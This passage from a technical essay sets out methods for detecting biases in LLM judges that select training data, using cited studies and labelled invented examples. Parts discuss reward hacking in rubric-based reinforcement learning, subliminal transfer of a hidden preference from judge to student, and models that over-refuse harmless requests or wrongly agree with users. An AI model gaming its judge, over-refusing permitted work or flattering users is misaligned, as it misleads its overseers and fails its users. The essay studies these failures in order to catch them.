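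Subtracting the rate at which harmless rewrites change the score can change the conclusion. When Doddapaneni and colleagues altered answers so that they broke an instruction, GPT-4 Turbo changed its score for 43% of them under a simple prompt and 20% under a prompt with a rubric. It also changed its score for 29% of harmless rewrites under the simple prompt and 4% under the rubric. The differences, 14 and 16 points, are nearly the same, so the rubric mostly seems to have made the scores less likely to change at all. Without the subtraction, it would seem to have made the judge worse. The comparison is rough because the harmless rewrites came from all kinds of task.

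Results for one type of defect don't carry over to another. *EngTrace* (2025) planted 60 conceptual errors in engineering solutions, each misstating a rule or formula without changing any numbers. To get credit for catching an error, a judge had to flag the altered step and accept the original version. Four judges caught at most about a third of the errors, whereas judges were much better at detecting missing fields in argument diagrams.

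Someone also has to confirm that each planted defect is present. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, had a model edit 16 transcripts of AI agents to violate a rubric, and human reviewers then had to change 14 of them. After these changes, Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 of the violations and three other judges caught 14 each, but with so few cases the difference could easily be chance. A parser can confirm syntax errors and missing fields.

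For the workplace dilemmas, a script could break the 200 valid candidates from the length test in several ways and leave the justification as it was. One copy gets a surplus bracket so that it no longer parses, another has "it depends" in the choice field, and another has no choice field. The selecting judge scores each copy with its usual prompt. Invented results might look like this, with 7 as the pass mark:

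| Version | Scored 7 or more | Average penalty | Length that would offset it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 80% | none | none |
| Surplus bracket | 71% | 0.3 points | 1.4 times as long |
| "It depends" in the field | 60% | 0.6 points | 2 times as long |
| No choice field | 17% | 1.8 points | 8 times as long |

The last column uses the invented fit's loading of 0.6 points per doubling of length. A candidate with an extra bracket needs to be only 1.4 times as long as a valid rival to get the same score. Even at equal length, the invalid candidate would outscore the valid one about 42% of the time if the random error in each score had a standard deviation of one point. The missing field is a smaller worry because a candidate without it would need to be eight times as long as its rival to match its score, and few are.

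Scoring the broken copies again, with a line in the prompt that names the defect, can help show whether the judge missed the bracket error or gave it little weight. If the score then drops sharply, the judge had probably missed the defect; if it hardly moves, the judge gives the defect little weight. *ErrEval* (2026) gives an example in which a Llama 3 judge had overrated a generated question, but gave a lower score, closer to the human one, once the prompt included the type of error. The added line may itself prompt the judge to deduct something, so some intact copies should be scored with a line naming a harmless feature.

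The judge's written reasons also provide evidence if they are graded strictly. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* includes a prompt for checking these reasons that gives credit only if they identify the specific planted error. A judge gets no credit for criticising something else or simply preferring the better answer.

### Refusals

Whether a refusal is invalid depends on the task. In the workplace dilemmas, a candidate that declines to choose has failed to answer. When a prompt asks for help with a crime, the developer may want the student to learn to refuse. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) had models edit people's texts, some of them offensive, and dropped the cases where a model refused. *PsychEthicsBench* (2026), which tests models on mental health ethics, records refusals but tells its judge that a refusal isn't an ethical violation in itself. The pipeline's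 validity rule needs to specify when a refusal is invalid, because the judge and the people the data is meant to serve may treat refusals differently.

Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, compared judges with users on 49,938 pairs of chatbot answers. A classifier separated ethical refusals, which cite harm or rules, from technical ones, which cite a limitation such as having no live data. Ethical refusals won 8% of their comparisons when users decided, 31% with GPT-4o and 27% with Llama 3 70B. Part of this gap arises because users declared far more ties. Regressions that held length and similarity to the prompt fixed give a better idea of the penalty, here in percentage points relative to an ordinary answer:

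| | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical refusal, chance of winning | −32 | −12 | −23 |
| Ethical refusal, chance of losing | +27 | +6 | +16 |
| Technical refusal, chance of winning | −20 | −20 | −29 |
| Technical refusal, chance of losing | +15 | +18 | +25 |

Both judges were more lenient than users towards ethical refusals, but not towards technical ones. Pasch suggests that safety training leads models to treat ethical refusals as responsible behaviour, but did not test that explanation and takes no position on whether users or judges were right.

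The regression on judge scores should therefore have a column for refusals, separate from the one for malformed answers. If the pool mixes ordinary and harmful prompts, the effect of refusing must also be estimated separately for each kind. Suppose a judge deducts two points for refusing an ordinary request and adds two for refusing a harmful one, as most developers would want. If the two kinds of prompt carry equal weight in the regression, the average effect of refusing is zero, the same as for a judge that ignores refusals.

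## Testing whether the judge favours one answer over another

In the invented fit, a candidate for B scored 0.8 points higher than an equally long candidate for A. Whether that gap is a fault depends on the criterion. A judge that marks exam answers for correctness should score right answers well above wrong ones, and it would be useless if it scored them about the same. The judge of the workplace dilemmas is told to score only the quality of the justification, and the dilemmas have no correct option. A gap there means that the judge favours B, unless the candidates for B are better argued.

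Even when the criterion is correctness, the regression should treat "chose the correct option" and "chose B" as separate features, provided the correct option is A on some questions and B on others. The judge should reward choosing the correct option, but any further credit for B, with correctness held fixed, is unintended.

Correctness and quality of reasoning are easy to confuse when a question has a right answer but the judge is meant to grade the reasoning. *BiasScope* (2026) describes judges that give high scores to flawed reasoning with a correct conclusion and undervalue valid logic with a wrong one. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes a similar error, called fallacy oversight, in which the judge looks at the final result and ignores mistakes in the reasoning. We should still expect a judge of reasoning to favour the correct option to some extent, because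 good reasoning reaches the right answer more often than bad reasoning.

### Changing only the choice

When a judge gives higher scores to candidates that choose B, an experiment can help show whether the judge favours B or those candidates contain better arguments. The experimenter rewrites a candidate to change only its choice, separately rewrites the same original to change only its wording, and compares how much each rewrite shifts the score.

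When a candidate's answer is switched for this test, its justification has to change along with the letter in the choice field. Otherwise the two contradict each other, and a judge would be right to lower the score. A model can rewrite the whole justification for the other option, keeping the length, tone and number of considerations the same. Alternatively, the test can use only candidates that weigh both sides before deciding, so that only the choice field and the last sentence or two have to change. This keeps the reasons nearly constant, although they may lead more naturally to one conclusion. With either method, people who don't know which version is the original should confirm that the two are equally well argued.

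It helps to swap in both directions. Invented results for the dilemmas might look like this:

| Rewrite | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| From A to B | +0.60 |
| From B to A | −0.90 |
| Same choice, new wording | −0.15 |

Rewriting alone lowers the score by 0.15 points, perhaps because the new text reads a little worse. After correcting for that, switching to B raises the score by 0.75 points and switching to A lowers it by 0.75, so nearly all of the 0.8 loading is a preference for B. If the uncorrected changes had been −0.05 for switching to B and −0.25 for switching to A, the preference would be only 0.10 points, and most of the loading would come from better arguments for B in the pool.

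The judge might also favour the letter B, or the option listed second. To check, one can swap the labels on half the items, so that telling the manager becomes option B. A judge that favours speaking to the colleague will still favour it as option A, while one that favours the letter B will switch to telling the manager.

Changes in wording can greatly affect a judge's verdicts when the criterion is correctness. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) kept the image, question and answer fixed and varied only the accompanying explanation, which should not have affected a verdict on correctness. Ordinary plausible explanations shifted the verdicts about as much, on average, as deliberate attempts at persuasion.

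### Edits that should change the verdict

A judge that gives every candidate a 7 would pass the choice-swap test perfectly, so the test should be paired with edits that ought to change the score. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how seven judges responded to edits that should change the score and to edits that should not. The criterion was whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Some edits widened the claim's "scope", for instance from one river basin to all basins. Others increased its "strength" by making it more definite, for instance by deleting "may". Control edits changed only the formatting, the register or the order of clauses.

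One family of models wrote the edits, a second checked them, and the judges came from other families. Three people then read each pair of sentences without knowing which was the original and decided whether either claimed more than the evidence allowed. Of the 288 edits meant to change the claim, 246 passed, as did 96 of the 190 controls. Each judge graded the sentences on a scale, and the team turned the grades into verdicts using a cutoff that left the verdict unchanged for at least 90% of the control edits. The table shows how often each judge's verdict changed:

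| Judge | Control edits | Wider scope | Greater strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 62.9% | 50.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 9.4% | 47.4% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.2% | 47.4% | 34.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.2% | 40.5% | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.4% | 36.2% | 14.0% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 2.1% | 23.9% | 10.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.1% | 9.5% | 9.2% |
| Average | 5.5% | 38.3% | 26.2% |

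On average, across all the edits that should have changed the verdict, the judges changed it only 31.9% of the time. Their verdicts were stable, but often because they missed a real change or gave it too little weight. Most of the seven judges are small or inexpensive models, and stronger ones may do better.

The judges changed their verdicts more often when an edit widened a claim's scope than when it made the claim stronger, by 12.1 percentage points (bootstrap interval 5.2 to 18.9). Both kinds of edit are real changes, so this gap does not show how the judges treat harmless ones. The gap was in the same direction for all seven judges, though for Llama 4 Scout it was only 0.3 points. The division into scope and strength edits is rough. Deleting the conditions under which an effect appeared counts as a change of strength, but it changed the verdict 37.9% of the time, more often than two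 of the four kinds of scope edit. Deleting a hedge changed the verdict 21.0% of the time.

These edits changed the strength of a claim rather than the option a candidate chose, but the same design can be used for the dilemmas. In addition to swapping the choice, one could remove a justification's strongest argument or insert a step that doesn't follow. If swapping the choice moves the score by 0.75 points and removing the argument moves it by 0.2, the judge is responding more to the choice than to the reasoning it was asked to grade.

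The experiment also shows how hard it is to change a sentence's wording without changing its claim. Chen and colleagues had planned to include padded sentences among the controls, but the model that wrote them added phrases such as "as is well known", which look like filler but assert something. In 67.4% of the 46 items in the first batch, most readers thought the claim had changed. Three revisions of the prompt didn't fix this, but a program that rejected a fixed list of phrases reduced the figure to 10.9%. The readers still disagreed too much about padding, so the team left it out of the results.

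### When one feature predicts the labels

Another way to look for a preference is to compare the judge with human labels, but this can mislead if a simple feature predicts the labels. Chen and colleagues trained predictors that saw only surface features, such as length, punctuation and short strings of characters. On four public collections of paired answers, the predictors picked the preferred answer 55% to 67% of the time. The highest figure, 67.4%, was for human votes from MT-Bench, so people may partly have been voting on length or style.

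RewardBench, a benchmark for models that score answers, reports keeping its preferred answers no longer than the rejected ones, so that a judge couldn't score well by favouring long answers. In the released data, the preferred answer is longer in 40.3% of pairs, so the constraint evidently didn't hold for every pair. A rule that always picks the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time. The length control therefore reversed the confound, and a judge that favours short answers would look better than it is.

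If 60% of the better justifications in a hand-labelled set argue for B, a judge that always picks B will agree with people 60% of the time. It helps to calculate this baseline before interpreting the judge's agreement rate.

### Agreement with the judge's own answer

A judge may favour whichever option it would have chosen. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, tested a related idea, that judges mark other models' answers more accurately on questions they answer correctly themselves. Eleven judges marked answers from three weaker models as correct or incorrect. The correlation between answering a question correctly and marking an answer to it correctly was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset, after controlling for whether the marked answer was correct.

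If the judge had simply compared each answer with its own, its own mistakes would have become marking mistakes and the correlation would have been much stronger. When the team put the judge's answer into the prompt as a reference, the correlation did rise, exceeding 0.5 in 22 of the 33 combinations. Lin and colleagues warn that a judge with a wrong reference may penalise a correct answer for not matching it. On one large set of multiple-choice questions, using the judge's answer as a reference improved the marking only for judges that could answer more than half the questions correctly.

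The study didn't test whether judges give extra credit to answers that agree with their own, and a dilemma has no correct answer that could override a judge's opinion. Any such extra credit is easy to measure by having the judge first answer each dilemma several times, in separate conversations, and recording its usual choice in the table. The regression then gets one more column, with a loading b₄, for candidates that made the same choice as the judge. The gap between B and A is b₁ + b₄ on dilemmas where the judge prefers B and b₁ − b₄ where it prefers A.

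Suppose that b₁ is zero, b₄ is one point, and the judge prefers B on 90% of the dilemmas, with every dilemma counting equally. The average gap is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points. The original regression, without the extra column, would show this as a loading on B, although the judge has no general preference for B and only rewards agreement with its own choice. On a new set of dilemmas where it prefers A, the same judge would push the training data towards A. If the judge prefers B on every dilemma, the two columns are identical and the regression can't separate the two effects.

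### Favour for the judge's own outputs

Judges also tend to favour text from their own model, as Ansari and colleagues found with medical answers. In a pool from several generators, this can look like a preference for one answer. If the judge's own model chooses B more often than the other generators do, the higher scores the judge gives that model's outputs go mostly to candidates that choose B.

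Measuring self-preference requires some way to allow for quality, since a strong model's answers may deserve its high marks. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, do this with reference scores from people. Their regression is

judge's score = judge constant + β · reference score + γ · (own answer) + λ · (same family) + criterion constant + error.

The judge constant accounts for some judges being stricter than others, and β measures how closely a judge's scores follow the reference. "Own answer" is 1 if the judge's model wrote the answer. "Same family" is 1 if a different model from the same family wrote it, such as another Claude model when Claude is the judge. The loading γ is the self-preference, the extra points a judge gives its own answer over an equally good one from an unrelated model. In one of the paper's illustrations, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25. If two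 answers both have a reference score of 0.5, the judge gives its own answer 0.65 and the unrelated model's answer 0.40.

Nine models each answered 596 prompts and then scored all the answers on up to six criteria, such as completeness and factual accuracy. Three trained annotators scored the same answers. The GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, two older Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B marked its own down. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale where most averages lay between 0.90 and 1.0, but about as large as the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These judges date from 2023 and 2024, so the method is now more useful than the estimates.

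The judges gave longer answers higher scores, but this association effectively disappeared once the regression included the reference scores. On these prompts, the judges seem to have rewarded length no more than people did.

The method assumes that the reference scores measure quality without bias, and that people and judges share any other biases. If a judge likes long answers more than people do and its own answers are short, its preference for length can offset and hide its self-preference. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Noise in the reference scores can also make a fair judge appear to favour itself. Suppose that half the variation in the human scores within each group of answers is noise, that the judge's own answers are really 0.2 points better than the rest, and that the judge is perfectly fair, with a true β of 1. The regression then estimates β at 0.5, which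 explains only 0.1 of the 0.2 points, and attributes the other 0.1 to self-preference. As a check, the team replaced the human scores with averages from judges in other families and got similar results.

The regression has no constant for each prompt, but adding one is simple, and replacing "own answer" with "chose B" adapts it to the dilemmas:

judge's score = item constant + β · people's score + b₁ · (chose B) + b₃ · log₂(length) + error.

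Here b₁ is the judge's preference for B among valid candidates that people rated equally. The assumption about the reference is harder to defend for dilemmas, because people probably also find arguments for their own side more convincing. If people and the judge both favour B by half a point and β is 1, the estimate of b₁ is zero. Recruiting as many raters who would choose A as raters who would choose B should reduce this problem.

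Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used the combined verdict of three language models as the reference for which answer was better. In one comparison, the reference favoured Qwen2.5-72B's answers over Llama-3.1-70B's 54.5% of the time. The Qwen judge favoured its own answers 52.3% of the time, more often than the Llama judge did (50.0%) but less often than the reference, so if anything it underrated them. Small judges showed much more self-preference. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, chose its own answers 41.7 percentage points more often than the reference did, compared with 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter model.

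The same study tested the effect of wording alone by having another model rewrite the answers of two Llama base models in one common, "attractive" style. The smaller model's self-preference fell from 18.7 points to 7.2 and the larger one's from 3.3 to 1.4, which suggests that much of the self-preference depended on style rather than content. The model that did the rewriting was one of the three on the reference panel, so it was left out of the panel for this test.

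Labels that name an answer's source can also bias the judge. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) attached invented sources to answers and found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured those attributed to an expert, then a human, then a language model, then an unknown source. A pipeline can avoid this bias by removing all information about an answer's origin before the judge reads the answer, but this won't remove self-preference, which persists without labels.

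### Political judgments

Judging political text raises the same worry as judging the dilemmas, because there is no agreed answer to check the judges against. *PoliticsBench* (2026), which measures the political values of language models, selected three judges from different parts of the political spectrum it had observed. Grok-4.1 was furthest right, GPT-4.1-mini furthest left and Claude 3.7 Sonnet near the middle. The judges scored three control texts, with positive scores meaning left-leaning and negative scores meaning right-leaning. The left-leaning text averaged 50.1, the right-leaning text −62.3 and the balanced text 15.5.

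The judges agreed closely with each other, so comparing them would not have revealed that they all placed the balanced text to the left of zero. With only one balanced text, it is unclear whether the 15.5 offset arose because the judges all score neutral text too far left or because this text leans slightly left.

*Poli-Bias* (2026) tests whether models treat countries differently in international conflicts, using Claude to compare the responses to two versions of each scenario. To check whether Claude itself favoured some countries, the team masked the country names, which changed the scores only slightly. A judge from another model family rescored every pair and led to the same main conclusions. Two people also rated 50 pairs without seeing the judges' assessments, and they agreed reasonably well with Claude.

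Both studies ask judges to rate political lean or unequal treatment, not the quality of an argument. Masking would also be less useful for the dilemmas, because the justification shows which option the candidate chose even when the choice field is hidden.

### How a preference changes the selected data

In *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment*, Zeng, Yang and Yang (2026) studied how data-selection rules affect the trained model's behaviour. They used each rule to select 10% of the tokens from a pool of about 300,000 instruction–answer pairs, then fine-tuned the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each selection. The rules selected examples at random, by high loss (those the model predicted worst), by a quality score, or for diversity. The team measured over-representation with an enrichment ratio, a feature's share of the selected data divided by its share of the pool.

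| Selection rule | Long answers, ratio | Refusal phrases, ratio | Agreement with the user's premise, ratio | Trained model's answer length, tokens | Refused harmful requests | Refused harmless requests | Wrongly agreed with the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 | 184 | 81.2% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| High loss | 1.42 | 1.25 | 1.31 | 202 | 76.9% | 11.3% | 28.5% |
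| Quality | 1.68 | 1.47 | 1.22 | 207 | 85.1% | 14.4% | 26.8% |
| Diversity | 1.07 | 1.03 | 1.06 | 189 | 82.3% | 10.4% | 25.4% |

The high-loss and quality rules produced models with similar task scores, 70.8 and 71.6, but the models' refusal rates on harmful requests differed by more than eight points. Agreement with the user's premise is the feature closest to a semantic choice. The high-loss rule selected for it most strongly, and the resulting model also wrongly agreed with users most often.

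Zeng and colleagues conclude that the selected data predict the direction of the change, but their results include an exception. The data chosen by the high-loss rule over-represented refusal phrases by a quarter, yet the model trained on them refused harmful requests less often than the model trained on randomly selected data. It refused harmless requests more often, so perhaps the extra refusals in its training data were mostly responses to harmless requests, but counting refusals without looking at the requests can't show whether they were.

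The study used one base model, and it describes the quality score only in general terms, as coming from a judge, a reward model or a simple rule. Its selectors also chose among different prompts, so a selector could have raised the share of refusals by choosing harmful requests more often, without favouring refusals over answers to the same request. Best-of-n selection keeps one candidate for every prompt, so it can't change the mix of prompts.

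For the dilemmas, the enrichment ratio is B's share of the selected candidates divided by B's share of the pool. In the first section's example, which has one equally well-argued candidate per option, best-of-n selection would pick B about 71% of the time if the judge gave B a bonus of 0.8 points, for a ratio of 1.43. The ratio covers only features that someone has coded, and the selected set can also have traits that don't show in any visible choice.

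## Measuring selection effects by cross-scoring with a fixed judge

How far selection moves the data depends on the candidates as well as the judge's loading. If all the candidates for an item are about equally long, even a judge that strongly rewards length can't pick a much longer answer. The number of candidates also matters, because the best of eight is usually more extreme than the best of two. The selection effect is the difference that the selection rule produces between the selected candidates and their pool. For best-of-n selection, a short formula predicts this effect.

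### From a loading to a shift

Suppose that a feature and the judge's score follow a joint normal distribution within each item, with correlation ρ. A candidate that scores one standard deviation above its item's average is then, on average, ρ standard deviations above average on the feature. The best of n candidates scores eₙ standard deviations above average, where eₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. Therefore

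average shift in the feature = ρ × (the feature's within-item standard deviation) × eₙ.

The multiplier eₙ is 0.56 for two candidates, 1.03 for four, 1.42 for eight and 1.77 for sixteen, so each doubling of the pool adds a little less than the one before.

The invented fit gave 0.6 points per doubling of length. If the within-item standard deviations are half a doubling for length and one point for scores, and length is unrelated to the other features, ρ is 0.6 × 0.5 / 1 = 0.3. With eight candidates, the shift is 0.3 × 0.5 × 1.42, or about 0.21 doublings, which makes the selected answers about 16% longer than the pool. With four candidates, they would be about 11% longer. If preference pairs match the best candidate with the worst, the length gap is twice the shift, because the worst is as far below average as the best is above it. With eight candidates, the chosen answer would be about 34%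 longer than the rejected one.

A judge that gives no weight to length can still select longer answers if it favors something that correlates with length. The formula captures this because it uses the plain correlation between length and score. Suppose half the candidates choose B and are 1.5 times as long as those that choose A, and the judge adds 0.8 points for B and nothing for length. The best of eight would then average about 12% longer than the pool.

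Real scores don't fit a normal distribution neatly. Stranges and Yang (2026), in *What Is Missing*, found that when a language model rated answers from 1 to 10, most ratings were 7, 8 or 9, and 42.78% of the pairs were tied. When several candidates tie for the top score and the pipeline chooses among them at random, the shift is smaller than the formula predicts. The coded table gives the real shift, so the prediction is most useful as a check. If the selected answers are 30% longer when the formula predicts 16%, perhaps a filter or the tie-breaking rule also favours length.

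### How noise inflates a judge's score for its own picks

Selection also favours candidates whose scores are too high by luck. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise,

where bias covers things like credit for verbosity or flattery. A selection rule acts on the sum, so it picks up some of each.

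Suppose quality, bias and noise are independent and account for 60%, 15% and 25% of the variance in scores within items. The best of eight candidates scores 1.42 standard deviations above its item's average, and this gain divides in the same proportions: 0.85 from quality, 0.21 from bias and 0.36 from noise. If the same judge scores the selected answers again, the 0.36 from noise disappears because the new errors are independent of the old ones. The 0.21 from bias remains because the judge still has the same bias, and only a judge without that bias would bring the gain down to 0.85.

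Averaging several scores before selecting reduces the inflation. With three scores per candidate, as in the self-rewarding experiment, noise would fall from 25% of the variance to 10% and would account for only 0.14 standard deviations of the gain. A judge that always returns the same score for the same text needs a different test, such as a reworded prompt, because repeated calls would all contain the same error.

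The problem is worse in reinforcement learning because the student keeps adapting to the judge. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) points out that the score on the training rubric is bound to rise, so the rise can't show whether the student improved or only learned the judge's quirks. The team had two judges from different model families re-score the answers without the rubric. Both scored the run trained only on retrieval signals lowest, below every run trained with the rubric.

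Such checks don't always confirm the gain. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, students trained with 1.7-billion-parameter judges all came to receive very high rewards from those judges. But when a separate judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored the students, the scores of those trained with non-reasoning judges eventually fell very low. The scores of those trained with reasoning judges peaked higher and declined less.

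Apart from the judge model, the two scoring setups should differ as little as possible. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the training judge and a panel of reference judges used the same prompts, the same rubrics and the same way of adding up the criteria, so a gap between their scores must come from the judges themselves. If the second judge had used a different rubric, the gap could also reflect disagreement about what counts as good. The paper treats its panel as a stronger reference, but not as the truth.

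*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes how to allow for one judge being stricter than another. Every 20 training steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another family both grade the student's answers. If one judge always scores half a point higher, the gap between their score curves stays constant, so a widening gap is the evidence of a problem. This comparison cancels out a bias that adds the same amount to every answer, but not a preference for long answers, which adds more as the student's answers get longer.

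### Scoring the pool and the selections

Cross-scoring means scoring a selected set with judges other than the one that selected it. When several data sets are being compared, one of these judges should be fixed, meaning that it scores every set with the same model version, prompt and scale, and selects none of them. Its errors then don't affect which candidates are picked, so selection doesn't inflate its scores through noise.

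Before selection, the team has to save the whole pool, including rejected and invalid candidates. Many pipelines store only the selected candidates, so nobody can tell whether a high score came from good selection or a good pool. Keeping everything also lets the team rescore all the data with another judge if the provider withdraws the fixed one.

The fixed judge then scores every candidate once, in shuffled order. Its prompt should not include the earlier scores, the name of the generator, or any sign of which candidates another judge picked. Each selected set is part of the pool, so computing its average requires no further calls. Because each candidate is scored only once, a candidate picked by two judges has the same score in both sets and can't create a difference between them. If scoring the whole pool costs too much, the judge can score a random sample of items instead, as long as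 it scores all the candidates for those items.

The selection effect is the selected candidate's fixed-judge score minus the average score of all candidates for the same item, averaged over items. The same calculation works for the share of candidates choosing B, the share that are invalid, and log length.

In the following invented example, judges P and Q each select the best of eight candidates for the same workplace dilemmas:

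| Scored by | Whole pool | P's selection | Q's selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge P | 7.3 | 8.6 | 8.0 |
| Judge Q | 6.2 | 6.9 | 7.4 |
| Fixed judge | 6.0 | 6.9 | 6.8 |

When each selection is scored by the judge that chose it, P's looks 1.2 points better than Q's, 8.6 against 7.4. But P also scores the unselected pool 1.1 points higher than Q does, so nearly all of the gap is a difference in severity, which is how low a judge scores on average compared with other raters of the same answers. The fixed judge scores the two selections only 0.1 points apart. It scores them 0.9 and 0.8 points above the pool, so both P and Q selected better answers by its standard.

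In the first row, P scores its own selection 1.3 points above the pool and Q's selection 0.7 above it. Some of that difference is noise, since P's picks include candidates that P happened to overrate. Having P score its own picks again would show how much. If a quarter of the variance in its scores is noise, the new average should be about 8.3. P's average for Q's picks is 8.0, and the remaining 0.3 points would then be a real difference in what the two judges reward.

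A gap of 0.1 could be noise if there are too few items. If there are 400 dilemmas and the difference between the fixed judge's scores for P's pick and Q's pick has a standard deviation of one point, the standard error is 0.05 and the 95% interval runs from about 0 to 0.2. Treating the selections as separate samples, each with a standard deviation of 1.5, would give a standard error of 0.11. Comparing item by item therefore roughly halves the standard error without requiring more scores.

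The shift formula also applies to the fixed judge's scores. If those scores have a standard deviation of one point within items, gains of 0.9 and 0.8 with eight candidates imply correlations of about 0.63 with P's scores and 0.56 with Q's. A team can also estimate these correlations directly, using all the candidates in the pool instead of only the winners. With four candidates per item, the same correlations would give gains of about 0.65 and 0.58. Going from four candidates to eight would therefore raise the gain by roughly a quarter of a point, which a team can weigh against the cost of generating and judging the extra candidates.

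A threshold requires more care, because it can drop every answer to an item. Suppose half the dilemmas are easy, with an average fixed-judge score of 7, and half are hard, with an average of 5. If a selecting judge's threshold keeps only answers to easy dilemmas, and these average 7.2, they score 1.2 points above the whole pool but only 0.2 above the average for easy dilemmas. The remaining point comes from dropping the hard dilemmas, which may leave the student with little practice on them. It's best to report these two parts of the gain separately.

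Two data sets can get the same average score from the fixed judge and still differ in content. P's selection might argue for B in 70% of items and Q's in 40%, and a fixed judge that favors neither option would give them the same average. If the fixed judge also favors B, it will score P's selection higher for that, so its own loadings need checking too.

### When the judge changes during training

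A judge used for measurement has to stay fixed, but it's less clear whether the judge that supplies the training signal should. Stranges and Yang compared the two while training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with online DPO, which generates and labels new pairs during training. The judge wrote a critique of what each answer was missing. The answer's rating was the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the answer and the critique, on the theory that the two would be more alike if less was missing. In one run the judge was a frozen copy of the starting model, and in another it was the model being trained, so it changed with every update.

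The training loss fell by 0.0059 with the fixed judge and by 0.0033 with the moving one. These drops are hard to compare because each run calculated its loss on pairs labelled by its own judge, and a lower loss may only mean that those labels were easier to learn. The win rates are more comparable, since gpt-4o-mini judged every trained model against the starting model on 1,000 test prompts. The win rates were 52.0% with the fixed judge, 51.3% with the moving one and 49.9% with random labels, and the differences weren't statistically significant. Stranges and Yang hypothesize that a moving judge may make training less stable because the target keeps changing.

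Evidence also supports letting the training signal change. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) trained a critic, a model that gives written feedback on a draft, together with the model that revises the draft. They argue that a fixed critic stops being useful as the revising model improves, because it keeps raising problems that model has already learned to avoid. With a critic that adapted, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on a writing benchmark rose from 72.33 to 76.72, a better result than with a fixed critic.

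Their scores came from the benchmark's official evaluator, not from the critic. A team can likewise update its selecting judges as often as it likes while one fixed judge scores the data from every round. Without the fixed judge, a higher score in round three than in round two could mean that the data improved or that the updated judge gives higher scores to data of the same quality.

### Separating the pool from the judge

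Teams often replace the generator and the judge at the same time. Suppose that a pipeline's first version used generator 1 and judge 1, its second uses generator 2 and judge 2, and the fixed judge's average for the selected data fell from 6.9 to 5.8. To find out which change was responsible, both generators have to answer the same prompts, and both judges have to select from both pools. These invented results give the fixed judge's averages:

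| | Before selection | Judge 1 selects | Judge 2 selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool 1 | 6.0 | 6.9 | 6.6 |
| Pool 2 | 5.5 | 6.3 | 5.8 |

Changing only the pool lowers the average from 6.9 to 6.3, a drop of 0.6. Changing only the judge lowers it from 6.9 to 6.6, a drop of 0.3. Together these account for 0.9 of the total drop of 1.1. The other 0.2 is the interaction, the extra loss from making both changes at once:

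5.8 − 6.3 − 6.6 + 6.9 = −0.2.

The size of each part depends on the starting point. With judge 2 already in place, changing the pool lowers the mean score by 0.8 points instead of 0.6. With pool 2 in place, changing the judge lowers it by 0.5 instead of 0.3. Averaging over the two starting points gives −0.7 for the pool and −0.4 for the judge, which add up to the full change of −1.1. These averages are simpler but don't show the interaction, so it makes sense to publish all four means.

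Comparing the selected data with the unselected pools helps explain the interaction. Judge 1's selection adds 0.9 points to pool 1 and 0.8 to pool 2, while judge 2's adds 0.6 to pool 1 and only 0.3 to pool 2. Something about pool 2 must make judge 2's selection less effective. Perhaps generator 2 writes more long, invalid answers, and judge 2 is lenient with them. The coded features of judge 2's picks would show whether that's right. If so, restoring judge 1 would recover half a point, but a validity check before judging might recover much of that.

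Estimating the interaction takes more data than estimating the other parts. If the four scores for each item vary independently with a standard deviation of one point, the standard error over 400 items is about 0.07 for the difference between two means and 0.10 for the interaction. An interaction of −0.2 would then be barely distinguishable from zero.

### Preferences that the measured features miss

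Kim and Choi (2026) used a much larger crossed design in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* to test whether a hidden preference can pass from a judge to a student through scores alone. Earlier work on subliminal learning had shown that a student can pick up a teacher model's preferences from text with no visible connection to them. In these experiments, the judge wrote none of the student's training text.

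The students were two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, which wrote lists of invented words or of numbers with two decimal places. The judge was a copy of the student's own starting model, made to favour one animal either by fine-tuning or by a system prompt that began "You love elephants". Its score for a list was the log-probability that it would write that list itself. Any list that contained the animals' names or broke the other format rules got the lowest score in its group. This judge is unusual because it has no stated criterion and gives no rating, so the results may not carry over to judges that grade against a rubric.

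Each student trained for 80 steps of GRPO, which compared eight lists per prompt. A second copy of the student, with the same starting weights and prompts, trained under a judge that favoured a different animal. Kim and Choi then measured how likely each student was to name one animal or the other when asked about its preferences. Both students often changed in the same direction for reasons unrelated to the animals. Subtracting one student's result from the other's removes this shared change, much as subtracting the pool's average removes a judge's severity.

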